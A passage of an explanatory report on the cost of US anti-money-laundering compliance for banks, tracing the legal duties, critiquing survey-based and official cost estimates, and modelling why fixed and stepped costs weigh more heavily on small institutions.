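# The cost of anti-money-laundering compliance and its burden on smaller institutions

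## What does anti-money-laundering law require of a bank, and what counts as its cost?

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. According to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, it typically has three steps: placement, when criminal money enters the financial system; layering, when transfers through many accounts obscure its origin; and integration, when the money reappears looking lawful.

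Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require private firms, especially banks, to help detect and prevent money laundering. In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, writes and administers the rules. Banks do the work at their own expense, and smaller banks have long complained that this expense is a heavier burden for them than for large competitors. Judging that complaint requires knowing what the work involves and which parts of it are included in the cost figures.

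### How the duties grew

American AML duties are based on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, which required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records that investigators could use. Money laundering itself became a federal crime only in 1986, under the Money Laundering Control Act. That law also banned "structuring", which means splitting cash deposits to stay under the reporting threshold. It required banks to set up procedures for checking their own compliance, which developed into today's compliance programmes.

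Congress then extended the law to more firms and added to their duties. A 1988 act covered businesses such as car dealers. In 1992 the Annunzio-Wylie Act introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a firm must file when a transaction looks criminal, and a 1994 act required the banking regulators to develop AML examination procedures. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, passed after the September 11 attacks, strengthened customer identification, required due diligence procedures and extended the programme requirement to all financial institutions. It also required regulators to consider a bank's AML record when the bank applies to merge with another.

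Over those three decades the work came to require more judgement. A teller can see that a deposit exceeds $10,000, but to decide whether to file a SAR, someone at the bank has to judge what is normal for a particular customer, which requires knowing something about the customer beforehand.

Similar duties spread abroad through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that issues recommendations for governments to write into their own law. *The Evolution of AML Regulations*, a short history by the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, dates the task force's founding to 1989 and lists the European Union's AML directives among later milestones. Governments have since proposed or adopted customer-identification duties for companies that rent out computing power. A few very large firms compete with many smaller ones in that market too, so the question of who bears the cost also arises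 there.

### One account, from opening to report

Suppose a company that runs a restaurant opens an account. Its three shareholders own 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the one with 10 percent manages the business. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that includes case studies of 11 banks and credit unions, describes what happens next.

The bank first identifies its customer. It collects a name, an address and an identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person, and uses them to verify the identity. The manual for US bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, describes the aim as a reasonable belief that the bank knows who the customer really is. (FFIEC is the council through which the federal bank regulators agree common examination standards.)

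Because this customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the individuals who own or control it. The rule covers anyone who holds 25 percent or more of the equity, directly or indirectly, and one individual with significant responsibility for managing the company. In the example, the bank records the two larger shareholders as owners and the third, who holds 10 percent, as manager. If the third shareholder had been a passive investor, the bank could have left that person out. Staff at several of the banks in GAO's study also collected documents from state agencies to confirm that a business had registered. Gathering and reviewing the information took an average of over an hour for a business account and about half an hour for a personal one.

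Banks used to repeat the ownership check each time the same company opened another account. Under a FinCEN order, a bank now checks the owners once per customer and updates the information when risk or new facts warrant it (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to write this change into the rule itself, with comments due by January 19, 2027.

The same proposal would add work elsewhere. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors justify it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, welcomed the proposal and presented it as part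 of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden (FDIC, 2026). For a bank with many immigrant business owners among its customers, the proposal could well increase the burden overall.

In August 2026, FinCEN also ended the separate duty of US companies to report their owners to the government, but banks must still ask their company customers who their owners are, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

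Next the bank establishes what the account is for and what activity to expect. A second person, often the officer in charge of BSA compliance, reviews the file for gaps and warning signs. The bank then assigns a risk rating, which determines how closely staff will watch the account. The law requires extra checks on some customers, including certain foreign banks and senior foreign political figures with private accounts.

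A bank monitors an account for as long as it is open. Smaller banks in GAO's study commonly relied on employees to notice odd behaviour and read daily transaction reports, while larger ones used software that raises alerts. If the restaurant deposits $9,500 in cash six times in three weeks, no deposit reaches the $10,000 threshold, but the pattern resembles structuring, so a teller or the software flags it. Someone reviews the alert and either closes it or opens an investigation, which might find that the restaurant deposits its takings twice a week.

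If no such explanation turns up, the bank must consider filing a SAR. It must file one if the transactions involve or add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade BSA requirements, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank sends the report to FinCEN, keeps it confidential, retains a copy for five years and continues to monitor the account.

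Very few alerts lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). One community bank with assets of $501 million to $600 million reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs. Banks therefore spend most of their effort on monitoring and investigation, which made up about 83 percent of the cost of suspicious activity reporting at the banks that could separate the figures. Completing and filing the reports made up about 7 percent.

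Some duties are not tied to a particular account. About every two weeks FinCEN sends banks a list of people under investigation, and each bank must search its records and report any match within 14 days. Banks must also keep records of identifying information for funds transfers of $3,000 or more and for cash purchases of instruments such as cashier's cheques between $3,000 and $10,000.

### The standing programme

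A bank that opens few accounts and files no SARs all year still has to maintain a compliance programme. It must put the programme in writing, and the board of directors must approve it and note the approval in its minutes. Four elements are compulsory:

- Internal controls, meaning the policies, procedures and processes by which the bank manages its laundering risk and meets the rules. Ultimate responsibility for them lies with the board, as FFIEC notes.
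- Independent testing, by the bank's own personnel or an outside party. The results must contain enough for a director or examiner to reach a conclusion about the whole programme. In GAO's study only the two largest banks tested in-house; the other nine hired auditors.
- Training for everyone whose duties require knowledge of the BSA. The rules prescribe no number of hours, and practice ranged from a video of about an hour at one small credit union to three hours or more with a consultant at a larger one. Examiners look for attendance records and dated materials, according to FFIEC.
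- A designated officer, or several, who coordinates and monitors compliance from day to day.

The programme must also contain the procedures for customer identification, due diligence and beneficial ownership that the restaurant went through at the counter. Examiners check that the bank follows its written procedures in practice. They also expect the programme to match the bank's risks, so a local bank with simple products can run a much lighter one than an international bank, but it must still include all four elements.

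FinCEN and three banking agencies proposed changes to these programme rules in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. According to the law firm Pillsbury, FinCEN's version would keep the same four elements but make risk assessment part of the internal controls and require the compliance officer to be based in the United States. In 2020, GAO described risk assessment as useful but not explicitly required. The proposal would make it mandatory, although most banks probably do it already.

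### What counts as a cost

Direct costs are those a bank can trace to AML work. GAO counted staff pay, specialised software, and the fees of auditors and other outside firms. The boundary is not always clear, however. One bank told GAO that its AML department's 2018 budget was about $13 million, but GAO estimated the bank's direct costs at about $15 million. GAO's estimate included the time of tellers and branch managers outside the department, while the budget included office space, travel and depreciation on computer systems. A survey that asks only for the compliance budget will miss the tellers' time, and it may miss more at a small bank, where compliance is often one part of somebody's job.

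Indirect costs are those that AML work shares with a bank's other activities. Office space is the usual example. Another is the time directors and senior managers spend on AML, though few banks are likely to record it. GAO excluded office space, computer depreciation and, where possible, the hours staff spend reading to keep up with the field. It also excluded the core software a bank uses for its daily business, even though some banks use that software for AML searches.

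Most of these costs recur every year. A new rule adds one-off costs because the bank has to study it, rewrite procedures, alter systems and retrain staff. When the beneficial-owner requirement took effect in May 2018, one small credit union that opened a single company account that year spent under $100 preparing for it. A bank with over $100 billion in assets spent an estimated $3.7 million, assigned two senior staff to the project for two years and trained about 4,000 people. Whether a study includes these one-off costs depends largely on the year it examines.

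GAO excluded fines, which are a cost of failing to comply. The federal government assessed about $5.2 billion in fines for BSA and AML violations between 2009 and 2015, but they fall on few banks in any year. Fear of them presumably affects what other banks spend. GAO also chose banks with no recent formal enforcement action over AML, so its figures are of little use for estimating the cost of repairing a programme that regulators have found deficient.

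The hardest cost to see is the business a bank turns away. Ten of the 11 banks, all but the largest, told GAO that they limited compliance costs by avoiding certain products, customers or places. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses such as cheque cashers. Five offered no online banking or online account opening, partly to limit compliance costs. One small community bank decided against a branch near a college because monitoring many international students would cost too much. The lost income doesn't appear in a compliance budget, and avoiding risky customers makes that budget smaller because the bank has fewer alerts to investigate. If small banks turn away more business than large ones, direct cost figures understate the difference in burden between them, but 11 banks are too few to establish whether they do.

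Other studies count different costs. GAO reviewed seven, published from 2016 to 2018, and judged their results not comparable. A survey for the Credit Union National Association covered only personnel costs. The data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions also counted technology and other business expenses, and included screening against sanctions lists, which both GAO and the Bank Policy Institute, an association of large banks, left out. Refinitiv, a technology vendor, asked only about know-your-customer and due diligence work. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank, calculated its figure without surveying banks, by multiplying official estimates of the hours each requirement takes by an hourly wage and adding an allowance for implementation and training. GAO's summaries of the seven studies include no estimate for fines or for business turned away.

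### Cost relative to what, and small compared with what

A large bank spends more in total on compliance than a small one, so any comparison of burden needs a denominator, and three are commonly used.

Cost per customer, or per new account, follows the workload and helps a bank decide whether an account is worth having. It depends on the mix of customers, because a company takes longer to check than a person. Cost per dollar of assets is easy to calculate from the reports that banks file with regulators, but assets are a poor guide to activity because one large loan can be worth as much as thousands of small deposits. Cost as a share of operating expenses (noninterest expenses such as salaries, premises and software) shows how much of the running budget goes to compliance, but it makes a bank that spends less on everything else look more heavily burdened.

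Whether compliance appears to burden smaller institutions more than larger ones can depend on how its cost is measured. GAO found that direct costs took a larger share of operating expenses at the smaller banks it studied. At a credit union with at most $50 million in assets, that share was four times as large as at a bank with over $100 billion. Measured against assets, the credit union's direct costs were three times the bank's. But the staff cost of due diligence per new account was $8 at the credit union and $44 at the bank. This last measure covers only the checks made when an account is opened, not monitoring, testing or software.

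"Small" varies just as much. GAO set the limit at $50 million in assets for credit unions and $250 million for community banks, and called a bank very large above $50 billion. To decide which banks were community banks, it used the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's definition, which also depends on a bank's activities and geographic reach. A 2017 survey by state supervisors and the Federal Reserve counted every bank under $10 billion as a community bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, includes banks with up to $30 billion in its community bank group, according to American Banker's *OCC simplifies AML rules, explores 'anticompetitive' cores*. That is 120 times GAO's limit for a small community bank. OCC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2025) applies its minimum examination procedures to this group. In the Bank Policy Institute's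 survey, the smallest banks began at $50 billion, where GAO's "very large" category starts.

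## How much is spent on compliance worldwide, and how reliable are the estimates?

The most quoted estimates put worldwide spending at around $200 billion a year. They come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance data and software, and are based on surveys of about 900 to 1,200 managers. Official estimates are far smaller, but they cover only particular reports and records. Neither kind measures what banks spend on AML alone, and a rough calculation for US banks suggests that the survey totals greatly overstate that spending.

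### The LexisNexis totals

LexisNexis Risk Solutions first estimated the US cost at $25.3 billion a year, based on more than 150 responses from banks, investment firms, asset managers and insurers (*Anti-money laundering compliance costs U.S. financial services firms $25.3 billion per year*, 2018). Its next estimate added Canada and put the cost at more than $31.5 billion a year, based on 140 respondents (*North American Financial Services Firms Spend More than $31.5 Billion a Year*, 2019).

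LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Study* (2020) put the total at $180.9 billion for 17 countries, based on 898 respondents. The 2021 edition raised it to $213.9 billion, based on 1,015 respondents, and the 2022 edition to about $274 billion. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023) then reported $206.1 billion, based on 1,181 respondents, which appears to be the latest global total. These totals are only loosely global, since the 2020 and 2021 editions left out China, Japan and Switzerland, among others.

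The totals cover "financial crime compliance", which is wider than AML because it includes sanctions screening. The UK total in LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance 2024* (2024) also includes fraud checks on new customers, which make up 11.5 percent of the cost. Banks would have to do much of the sanctions screening even without AML rules, and they would check for fraud anyway because fraud costs them money.

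LexisNexis also has a commercial interest in the result. Its 2018 release recommended combining several compliance technologies. Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), which LexisNexis commissioned, advised institutions to find an outside technology partner and ended with an invitation to contact the company. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but outsiders cannot recalculate the totals because the reports give averages and percentages, not individual answers.

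### How a few hundred answers become a total

Each manager in the survey estimates what their firm spends in a year. The researchers average the answers within groups of similar firms, for example banks with assets of $1 billion to $10 billion, and multiply each average by the number of such firms in the country. They add the group totals to get a national total, and the national totals to get a global one. The 2020 and 2021 editions describe this method, with an adjustment for firms that run several compliance operations.

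Total spending is hard to estimate because a few firms account for most of it. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 financial firms, 900 small ones might spend $200,000 a year each, 90 medium ones $5 million each and 10 very large ones $200 million each. The total would be $2.63 billion, of which the 10 largest firms would spend $2 billion.

Suppose a researcher surveys 100 of these firms and multiplies their simple average cost by 1,000 to estimate the national total. If the sample matches the country exactly, with 90 small firms, nine medium ones and one giant, the average is $2.63 million and the estimate is correct at $2.63 billion. If a second giant replaces one of the small firms, the estimate rises to $4.63 billion. If a small firm replaces the only giant, it falls to $0.63 billion. The median, which is the cost at the firm in the middle, is much more stable, but it gives a total of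 only $200 million because the middle firm is small and larger firms do most of the spending.

Averaging within size groups, as LexisNexis did, is better than taking a single average across all firms, because the number of small firms that respond doesn't distort the estimate for the largest ones. But the estimate for the largest firms still depends on very few responses. If the sample includes only one of ten such firms, and that firm overstates its spending by $100 million, the estimated total rises by $1 billion.

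LexisNexis's groups were probably about as small. The North American part of the 2020 edition repeats the previous year's figure of $31.5 billion, so it presumably uses the same 140 responses. If these were spread evenly across two countries, four types of firm and four size bands, each group would have four or five responses.

The averages have varied about as much as one would expect with so few responses. In the 2018 survey, US firms with more than $10 billion in assets spent an average of $18.9 million. The average fell to $14.3 million in 2019, according to *Technology Takes Edge Off AML Costs*, an article from GARP, an association of risk managers, even though US respondents that year said their costs had been rising by 16 percent a year over the previous two years. In the 2021 edition the average was $20.5 million. Spending may well have grown over the whole period, but a fall of a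 quarter followed by a rise of 43 percent probably reflects changes in who answered more than changes in spending.

### Changes in coverage and method

The totals also change when the study covers different countries. Of the $33 billion increase between the 2020 and 2021 editions, $11.1 billion came from India, the Baltic states and eastern Europe, which the 2020 edition had not covered. The UK total fell from $49.5 billion to $39.8 billion, even though the average cost at a larger UK firm rose by 7 percent. This may be because the 2021 edition took its UK figure from a separate study. The regional figures in the 2021 edition add up to $217.3 billion, which is $3.4 billion more than the headline total of $213.9 billion. The Middle East figure is also exactly $3.4 billion, so LexisNexis may have left that region out of the headline total by mistake.

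By 2023 Forrester Consulting, a research firm, was running the survey. The global total was only slightly lower than in 2021, but its composition had changed completely:

| Region | 2021 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | $157.3 billion | about $85 billion |
| US and Canada | $42.0 billion | $61 billion |
| Asia-Pacific | $12.1 billion | $45 billion |
| Latin America | $5.9 billion | about $15 billion |

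The Asia-Pacific figure for 2023 comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2024). The two approximate figures are calculated from the 2023 release, which gave each region's cost as a percentage of North America's. Differences in the countries covered may explain some of the changes, especially in Asia. But spending in Europe can hardly have fallen by almost half while nearly all institutions were reporting higher costs.

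Canada's figures are even less stable. ABA Banking Journal reported 2022 totals of $56.7 billion for North America and $45.9 billion for the United States, which leaves $10.8 billion for Canada. A year later, Forrester estimated Canada's total at $2 billion, while the US total rose to $59 billion. The $10.8 billion figure was based on 29 Canadian respondents, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2022), and the $2 billion figure on about 32.

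Forrester's published method is simpler than the earlier one. Forrester multiplied the average reported cost in each region by the number of institutions there, and its description doesn't mention size groups. This matters because the North American sample was mostly big firms. Sixty-two percent had assets of at least $10 billion, 12 percent had more than $100 billion, and none had less than $100 million. The 2020 edition noted that the United States has over 6,000 financial institutions, many of them small.

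In the invented country, a sample of 100 firms with similar proportions would contain 38 small firms, 50 medium ones and 12 giants, and would give a total of $26.6 billion, ten times the true figure. The error in the US total could be much smaller, and Forrester may have weighted the answers without saying so. But if it used a simple average, the US total is almost certainly too high.

### The UK series

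LexisNexis produces its UK estimates with the consultancy Oxford Economics, and explains the method behind them more fully. Successive estimates put UK spending at £28.7 billion, £34.2 billion and £38.3 billion. The 2024 report dates the first figure to 2021 on one page and 2020 on another, so it is unclear whether estimated spending rose by a third over two years or three.

Oxford Economics' *The True Cost of Compliance* (2024) describes a survey of 254 senior compliance executives. The researchers scaled the answers up to a national total using official statistics on the number of firms. They calculated about £5 billion for the 750 firms with annual revenue between £5 million and £50 million (£6.8 million each) and about £33 billion for the 255 firms with higher revenue (£130 million each). They left out firms with revenue below £5 million, which are numerous but account for only 3 percent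 of turnover.

About 87 percent of the total therefore depends on one number, the £130 million for a larger firm. The researchers calculated it by applying the median ratio of compliance cost to assets under management, 0.43 percent for larger firms, to median assets of £30 billion, so it may not match what any respondent reported. Any error in the 2022 survey's cost levels also carries over to the 2023 total, because the researchers found the answers volatile from year to year and so raised the 2022 levels by the growth that firms reported in 2023.

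The same report gives an average spend of £188 million per UK firm. Multiplying this by all 1,005 firms gives £189 billion, about five times the published total and not far below the annual output of the UK financial sector. The previous edition, LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *UK Financial Services Sector Spending £22k Per Hour Fighting Fraud* (2023), had the same problem. It reported a mean of £194.6 million per firm but a total of £34.2 billion for just over 900 firms, or about £37 million each. Using medians makes the published totals more believable, but it also means that the estimate depends mostly on the choice between mean and median.

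It is also unclear what the percentages mean. The 2024 report presents the 0.43 percent as a share of revenue in one chart and as a share of assets under management in the method table. To match its respondents to the official statistics, the report assumes that a firm's annual revenue is a quarter of the assets it manages. At that ratio, a cost of 0.43 percent of assets would be 1.7 percent of revenue. The ratio looks far too high for fund managers, who typically earn well under 1 percent of the assets they manage.

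### What official estimates count

US agencies estimate the burden of AML rules separately for each form or record they require. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to estimate how long it takes people to provide each one.

FinCEN estimated the annual burden of SARs at $206 million and 5.4 million hours, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to Update Methodology for Calculating Regulatory Burden of SARs* (2020). Banks bore about 52 percent of it, and credit unions, money services businesses and other firms bore the rest. The Treasury Department (2024) counted about 20.6 million reports a year of cash transactions over $10,000, from 15,468 institutions, at eight minutes each. That is 2.7 million hours, or roughly $105 million at the hourly cost implied by the SAR estimate. The combined cost of both types of report is a little over 1 percent of LexisNexis's $25.3 billion estimate.

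Much of the difference comes from what the estimates cover. The two estimates leave out the costs of opening accounts, training, independent testing and most software. The SAR estimate includes investigating and evaluating cases, but FinCEN acknowledged in 2020 that it lacked the information to count some of the costs involved. SIFMA, a securities industry association, pointed out this acknowledgment in a later comment letter.

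Banks also dispute FinCEN's estimate of the time each SAR takes. FinCEN has used 1.98 hours, which ICBA (2024), the association of independent community banks, called "grossly undervalued". The Bank Policy Institute (BPI, 2024) proposed 21.41 hours, almost 11 times as high. It surveyed 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets and divided the annual working hours of their SAR-related staff by the number of SARs they filed.

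BPI represents banks that would benefit from lighter rules, and its 15 respondents are all very large. But its method seems better for measuring cost, because it presumably includes time spent on alerts that don't result in a SAR. For the community bank in GAO's study that reviewed about 7,000 alerts and filed nine SARs, even one minute per alert would mean 13 hours of review for each SAR. If FinCEN's $206 million estimate were too low by the same factor as its estimate of hours, the annual cost of SARs would be about $2.2 billion.

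The official figures for compliance programmes are harder to interpret. FinCEN's *Information Collection Request* estimates that the programme rules the agency proposed in April 2026 would take insurers, loan companies and banks without a federal regulator a total of 49,503 hours a year, up from 21,924 under the existing rules. That is about three and a half hours per expected response, which is too little time to run a compliance programme for a year, so the estimate must refer mainly to keeping the written programme up to date.

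FinCEN's November 2026 proposal on beneficial owners includes no dollar estimate of savings. According to Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, an investment newsletter, the agency estimated the number of company accounts that might be affected by multiplying 14,554 institutions by 1.5 new accounts per business day and 250 business days, which gives about 5.46 million a year. FinCEN conceded that it had little information to support the 1.5 figure. It also had little data on how many of the accounts belong to existing customers, the only accounts that would involve less work under the proposal.

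A planned FinCEN survey may eventually provide better data. In September 2025 the agency asked for comments on the survey, which would cover AML compliance costs at non-bank financial companies, according to *FinCEN Seeks Data on Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Expenses* (2025). The pilot it proposed in 2026 would go only to money services businesses, so it will provide little information about banks' costs.

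### A rough check for US banks

US banks' spending can also be estimated from their accounts. Banks insured by the FDIC had total operating expenses of roughly $460 billion in 2018. In GAO's case studies, direct AML costs were about 0.6 to 2 percent of operating expenses, depending on the size of the bank. Applying those percentages to the whole industry gives between $2.8 billion and $9.2 billion a year. LexisNexis's estimate for all US financial firms in the same year was $25.3 billion.

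Direct costs are probably in the lower half of that range, because large banks account for most of the industry's expenses and GAO found lower percentages at larger banks. But this estimate depends on a handful of institutions. A global bank with many foreign customers, or one under an AML enforcement action, may well spend a larger share than the banks GAO studied.

The two estimates also measure different things. LexisNexis includes insurers, asset managers, investment firms and the cost of sanctions screening, while the FDIC total leaves out credit unions. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the LexisNexis figure is wrong. But for both estimates to be right, these differences would have to account for $16 billion to $22 billion, or roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the LexisNexis total. That seems like a lot, given that banks handle most payments and account for about half of the SAR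 burden by FinCEN's count.

Some of the gap seems to come from companies other than large banks. LexisNexis attributed $13 billion of the total to firms with more than $10 billion in assets, at an average of $18.9 million each, which implies about 690 such firms. Only about 140 US banks were that large at the time. If they spent the average amount, their combined spending was about $2.6 billion, which is compatible with the rough check. Most of the $13 billion would then come from other kinds of company, and an error in counting those companies or estimating their costs would affect the total much more than an error about large banks.

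The later figures are harder to reconcile with the rough check. LexisNexis's US total more than doubled between 2018 and 2023, to $59 billion, while banks' operating expenses grew far more slowly. Either compliance took a rapidly growing share of financial firms' budgets, or much of the growth came from changes in the sample and method. The second explanation seems more likely for the last increase, from $45.9 billion to $59 billion, because the estimate for Canada fell by four-fifths in the same year.

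## Why would compliance cost a small bank more for its size?

The usual explanation for a heavier burden on small banks is that some of the compliance work is the same at every bank, and a small bank has less business to spread the cost over.

### The basic model

Suppose a bank's yearly compliance cost is F + vq, where F is a fixed cost that is the same whatever the bank's size, q is its volume of business, and v is the compliance cost that each unit of business adds. The cost as a share of business is then F/q + v, which falls towards v as the bank grows.

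Two hypothetical banks each pay a fixed compliance cost of $30,000 plus a variable cost of 0.5 percent of operating expenses. The small bank has operating expenses of $2 million, so it pays $30,000 plus $10,000, or 2.0 percent of its operating expenses. The large bank has operating expenses of $2 billion, so it pays $30,000 plus $10 million, or about 0.5 percent. The large bank spends about 250 times as much as the small one, but only about a quarter as much relative to its operating expenses.

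Most of the small bank's disadvantage would disappear with modest growth. Compliance would take up 1.0 percent of its operating expenses if those were $6 million, and 0.65 percent if they were $20 million. Growing another hundredfold, to $2 billion, would lower the share by only 0.15 percentage points. A fixed cost of this size can explain why very small banks pay more for their size than medium-sized ones, but not why medium-sized banks would pay much more for their size than very large ones.

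### Which duties are fixed

Written policies, the periodic independent test and reading new rules are the closest to fixed costs. A bank with 200 customers still needs a complete set of procedures and a test of the whole programme. *Reg burden hits small hardest*, a report in the trade publication Banking Exchange on a survey of community banks, makes a similar distinction between suspicious activity reporting, which costs more as volume grows, and basic systems and keeping up with the rules, which every bank has to pay for.

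In GAO's case studies, spending on internal controls and independent testing rose with a bank's size, but far more slowly than its assets. The smaller banks spent an average of about $1,800 a year on internal controls, while the two largest spent about $200,000 and $500,000. Banks that hired outside auditors for the independent test paid an average of about $14,000, while the two largest did the test themselves and spent about $400,000 and $600,000. The largest bank had at least 2,000 times the assets of the smallest.

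The $14,000 average also overstates what a tiny institution pays for testing. The two smallest credit unions spent about $14,000 and $16,000 on all their AML work. No bank in the study spent more than 18 percent of its total on testing, so these credit unions' tests cannot have cost more than about $2,900 each.

The costs of checking new accounts, reporting large cash transactions and training staff are mostly variable, and GAO's figures for them show little sign of economies of scale. One of the two largest banks spent far more on due diligence per new account than the two smallest credit unions, and the other spent slightly less. Each cash report cost $5 at both credit unions, $4 at one of the two largest banks and $8 at the other. Training costs per employee also followed no clear pattern by size.

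The cost of monitoring is partly fixed and partly variable. More transactions produce more alerts, but someone has to read the daily reports even when little happens. FinCEN's lists of people under investigation are a clearer example of a fixed cost, because every bank received the same 28 lists in 2018. One small credit union searched its records by hand, which took about eight hours per list, or 224 hours for the year. This work made up about 32 percent of its direct AML costs. The other ten banks used software, and most needed an hour or less per list.

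In GAO's study, the most clearly fixed duties, internal controls and testing, together made up about 12 percent of direct costs on average, while due diligence and reporting made up 57 percent. In the invented small bank, the fixed cost F is 75 percent of the total. That share is realistic only if much of F is for monitoring and searches that a bank must do however few customers it has.

### Costs that rise in steps

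Some compliance costs stay level for a while and then jump. A small bank can make AML compliance part of somebody's job, but at some point the work needs a full-time officer. The bank can't simply give that role to a junior employee, because the FFIEC tells examiners to confirm that the officer has suitable qualifications, authority, independence and resources.

Suppose the invented small bank grows and has to hire its first full-time officer, for $70,000 a year, when its operating expenses reach $10 million:

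| Operating expenses | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $40,000 | 2.0 percent |
| Just under $10 million | $80,000 | 0.8 percent |
| Just over $10 million | $150,000 | 1.5 percent |
| $20 million | $200,000 | 1.0 percent |
| $33 million | $265,000 | 0.8 percent |

The burden almost doubles when the bank makes the hire, and it doesn't return to 0.8 percent until the bank has more than tripled in size. Averages for broad size groups can easily hide such jumps because banks make the hire at different sizes.

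A bank's costs also jump when it buys its first monitoring system. The three smallest institutions in GAO's study had no such software. A community bank with $101 million to $200 million in assets paid about $7,200 a year for a system that flags activity outside preset rules. A bank with $1.1 billion to $5 billion in assets paid about $33,000 for one that also uses a customer's profile and past transactions. The larger bank had at least 5.5 times the assets but paid less than five times as much, so it got a better system for less money relative to its size.

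Software can also lower v. Two community banks checked the records for about 6,300 and 5,000 wire transfers by hand, and this work made up 13 and 16 percent of their direct AML costs. The two largest banks each handled over a million transfers, mostly automatically, and spent very little staff time on them. With automation, the burden could therefore keep falling with size even among banks for which F is negligible.

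The Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional Federal Reserve banks, simulated the effect of extra compliance staff on community banks' 2012 profits. It assumed annual pay of $70,000 in rural areas and $90,000 in cities. For banks with less than $50 million in assets, the results were as follows:

| Extra staff | Fall in the median bank's return on assets | Banks becoming unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| Half a person | 0.14 percentage points | 6 percent |
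| One person | 0.23 percentage points | 13 percent |
| Two people | 0.45 percentage points | 33 percent |

The simulation somewhat overstates the damage because it ignores the tax a bank saves when its profit falls. Its main scenario also assumes that larger banks hire fewer people in proportion to their staff, so part of the result follows from that assumption. But when the researchers reversed the assumption, the smallest banks were still among the most likely to become unprofitable. They had lower profits to begin with, so even a proportionate cost could harm them more.

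In *The Effects of Regulatory Compliance for Small Banks Around Crisis-Based Regulation*, Cyree found that small banks' staff numbers and average pay rose after the USA PATRIOT Act, a major change in AML law. That would fit the hiring of specialists, although other things changed at the same time.

### Risk and scrutiny

Large banks also have reasons to spend more for their size. GAO found that they tended to offer more products to a broader range of customers, which exposed them to more laundering risk. They therefore employed more compliance staff and had more elaborate controls. Foreign customers can require extra checks. Under the OCC (2025) procedures for community banks, examiners can also increase or reduce their scrutiny according to a bank's risk profile.

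In the model, higher risk means a higher v. But the large invented bank's v would have to rise from 0.5 to about 2.0 percent before its burden matched the small bank's.

Small banks can have risky customers too. One credit union in GAO's study, with assets of $101 million to $200 million, filed 17,691 reports of large cash transactions in 2018 because many of its customers ran money services businesses, while another in the same size range filed 42. At about $3 per report, the first credit union spent roughly $53,000 on them, more than the smallest credit unions spent on their entire programmes. Location can also matter. Lewis, Wallace and Thapa found that the PATRIOT Act increased compliance burdens particularly for community banks in states with casinos.

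A bank might also spend a smaller share on compliance because it does the work badly. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) checked this for 469 banks with assets of up to $10 billion, using supervisors' confidential ratings of their management. The larger banks spent less on compliance for their size, but there was no evidence that they performed worse, and top ratings tended to be more common among them. However, the ratings cover management in general, so a bank with a weak AML programme could still be rated well.

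### Vendors and specialists

Small banks may also pay higher prices for the same services. Installing and supporting a system costs a vendor money even if the customer hardly uses it, so vendors have a reason to set a minimum fee. If a vendor charges 10 cents per transaction but at least $10,000 a year, a bank with 20,000 transactions a year pays the fixed minimum, which works out to 50 cents per transaction.

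Small banks also have little bargaining power, especially with core providers, which supply the systems that banks use for accounts and payments. In 2022 the three largest core providers served more than 70 percent of US banks and credit unions, according to a survey cited in the OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025). Community banks told the OCC that providers bundled in services they didn't need, used non-disclosure agreements that hid prices, and sent long, confusing bills that took many staff hours to check for errors. Switching providers was expensive. Some banks reported good relationships with their providers.

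These complaints are about core systems in general, not AML software. But GAO's cost estimates exclude core systems, so they would leave out anything extra that small banks pay for those systems.

Regulators proposed closer supervision of core providers in September 2026. They were concerned about how little some providers tell banks, according to Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026). Closer supervision would not give a bank another supplier, though, and PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) treats banks' dependence on their core providers as the main problem.

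Rural banks may also struggle to find specialists. They pay lower wages, as the Minneapolis Fed's assumptions reflect, but a bank that needs a specialist only a third of the time may not find anyone nearby who wants the job. Commenters told the OCC that community banks had trouble attracting and keeping skilled staff, although they were discussing technology projects, not AML.

A bank may pay a consultant when it can't hire a specialist. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, analysed ten years of survey answers about all kinds of regulation. The smallest quarter of banks attributed 49 to 64 percent of their consulting costs to compliance, depending on the year, compared with 19 to 30 percent for the largest quarter. The difference for legal fees was statistically significant in only one year, perhaps because lawyers charge mainly for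 the work a bank brings them.

### Outsourcing and automation

Buying compliance as a service usually lowers F and raises v. The vendor spreads the cost of its software and specialists over many banks and charges each one by use. Suppose outsourcing cuts the invented bank's fixed cost from $30,000 to $10,000 but raises its variable cost from 0.5 to 1.0 percent of operating expenses. With operating expenses of $2 million, the bank's total cost falls from $40,000 to $30,000. If its operating expenses were above $4 million, doing the work in-house would be cheaper.

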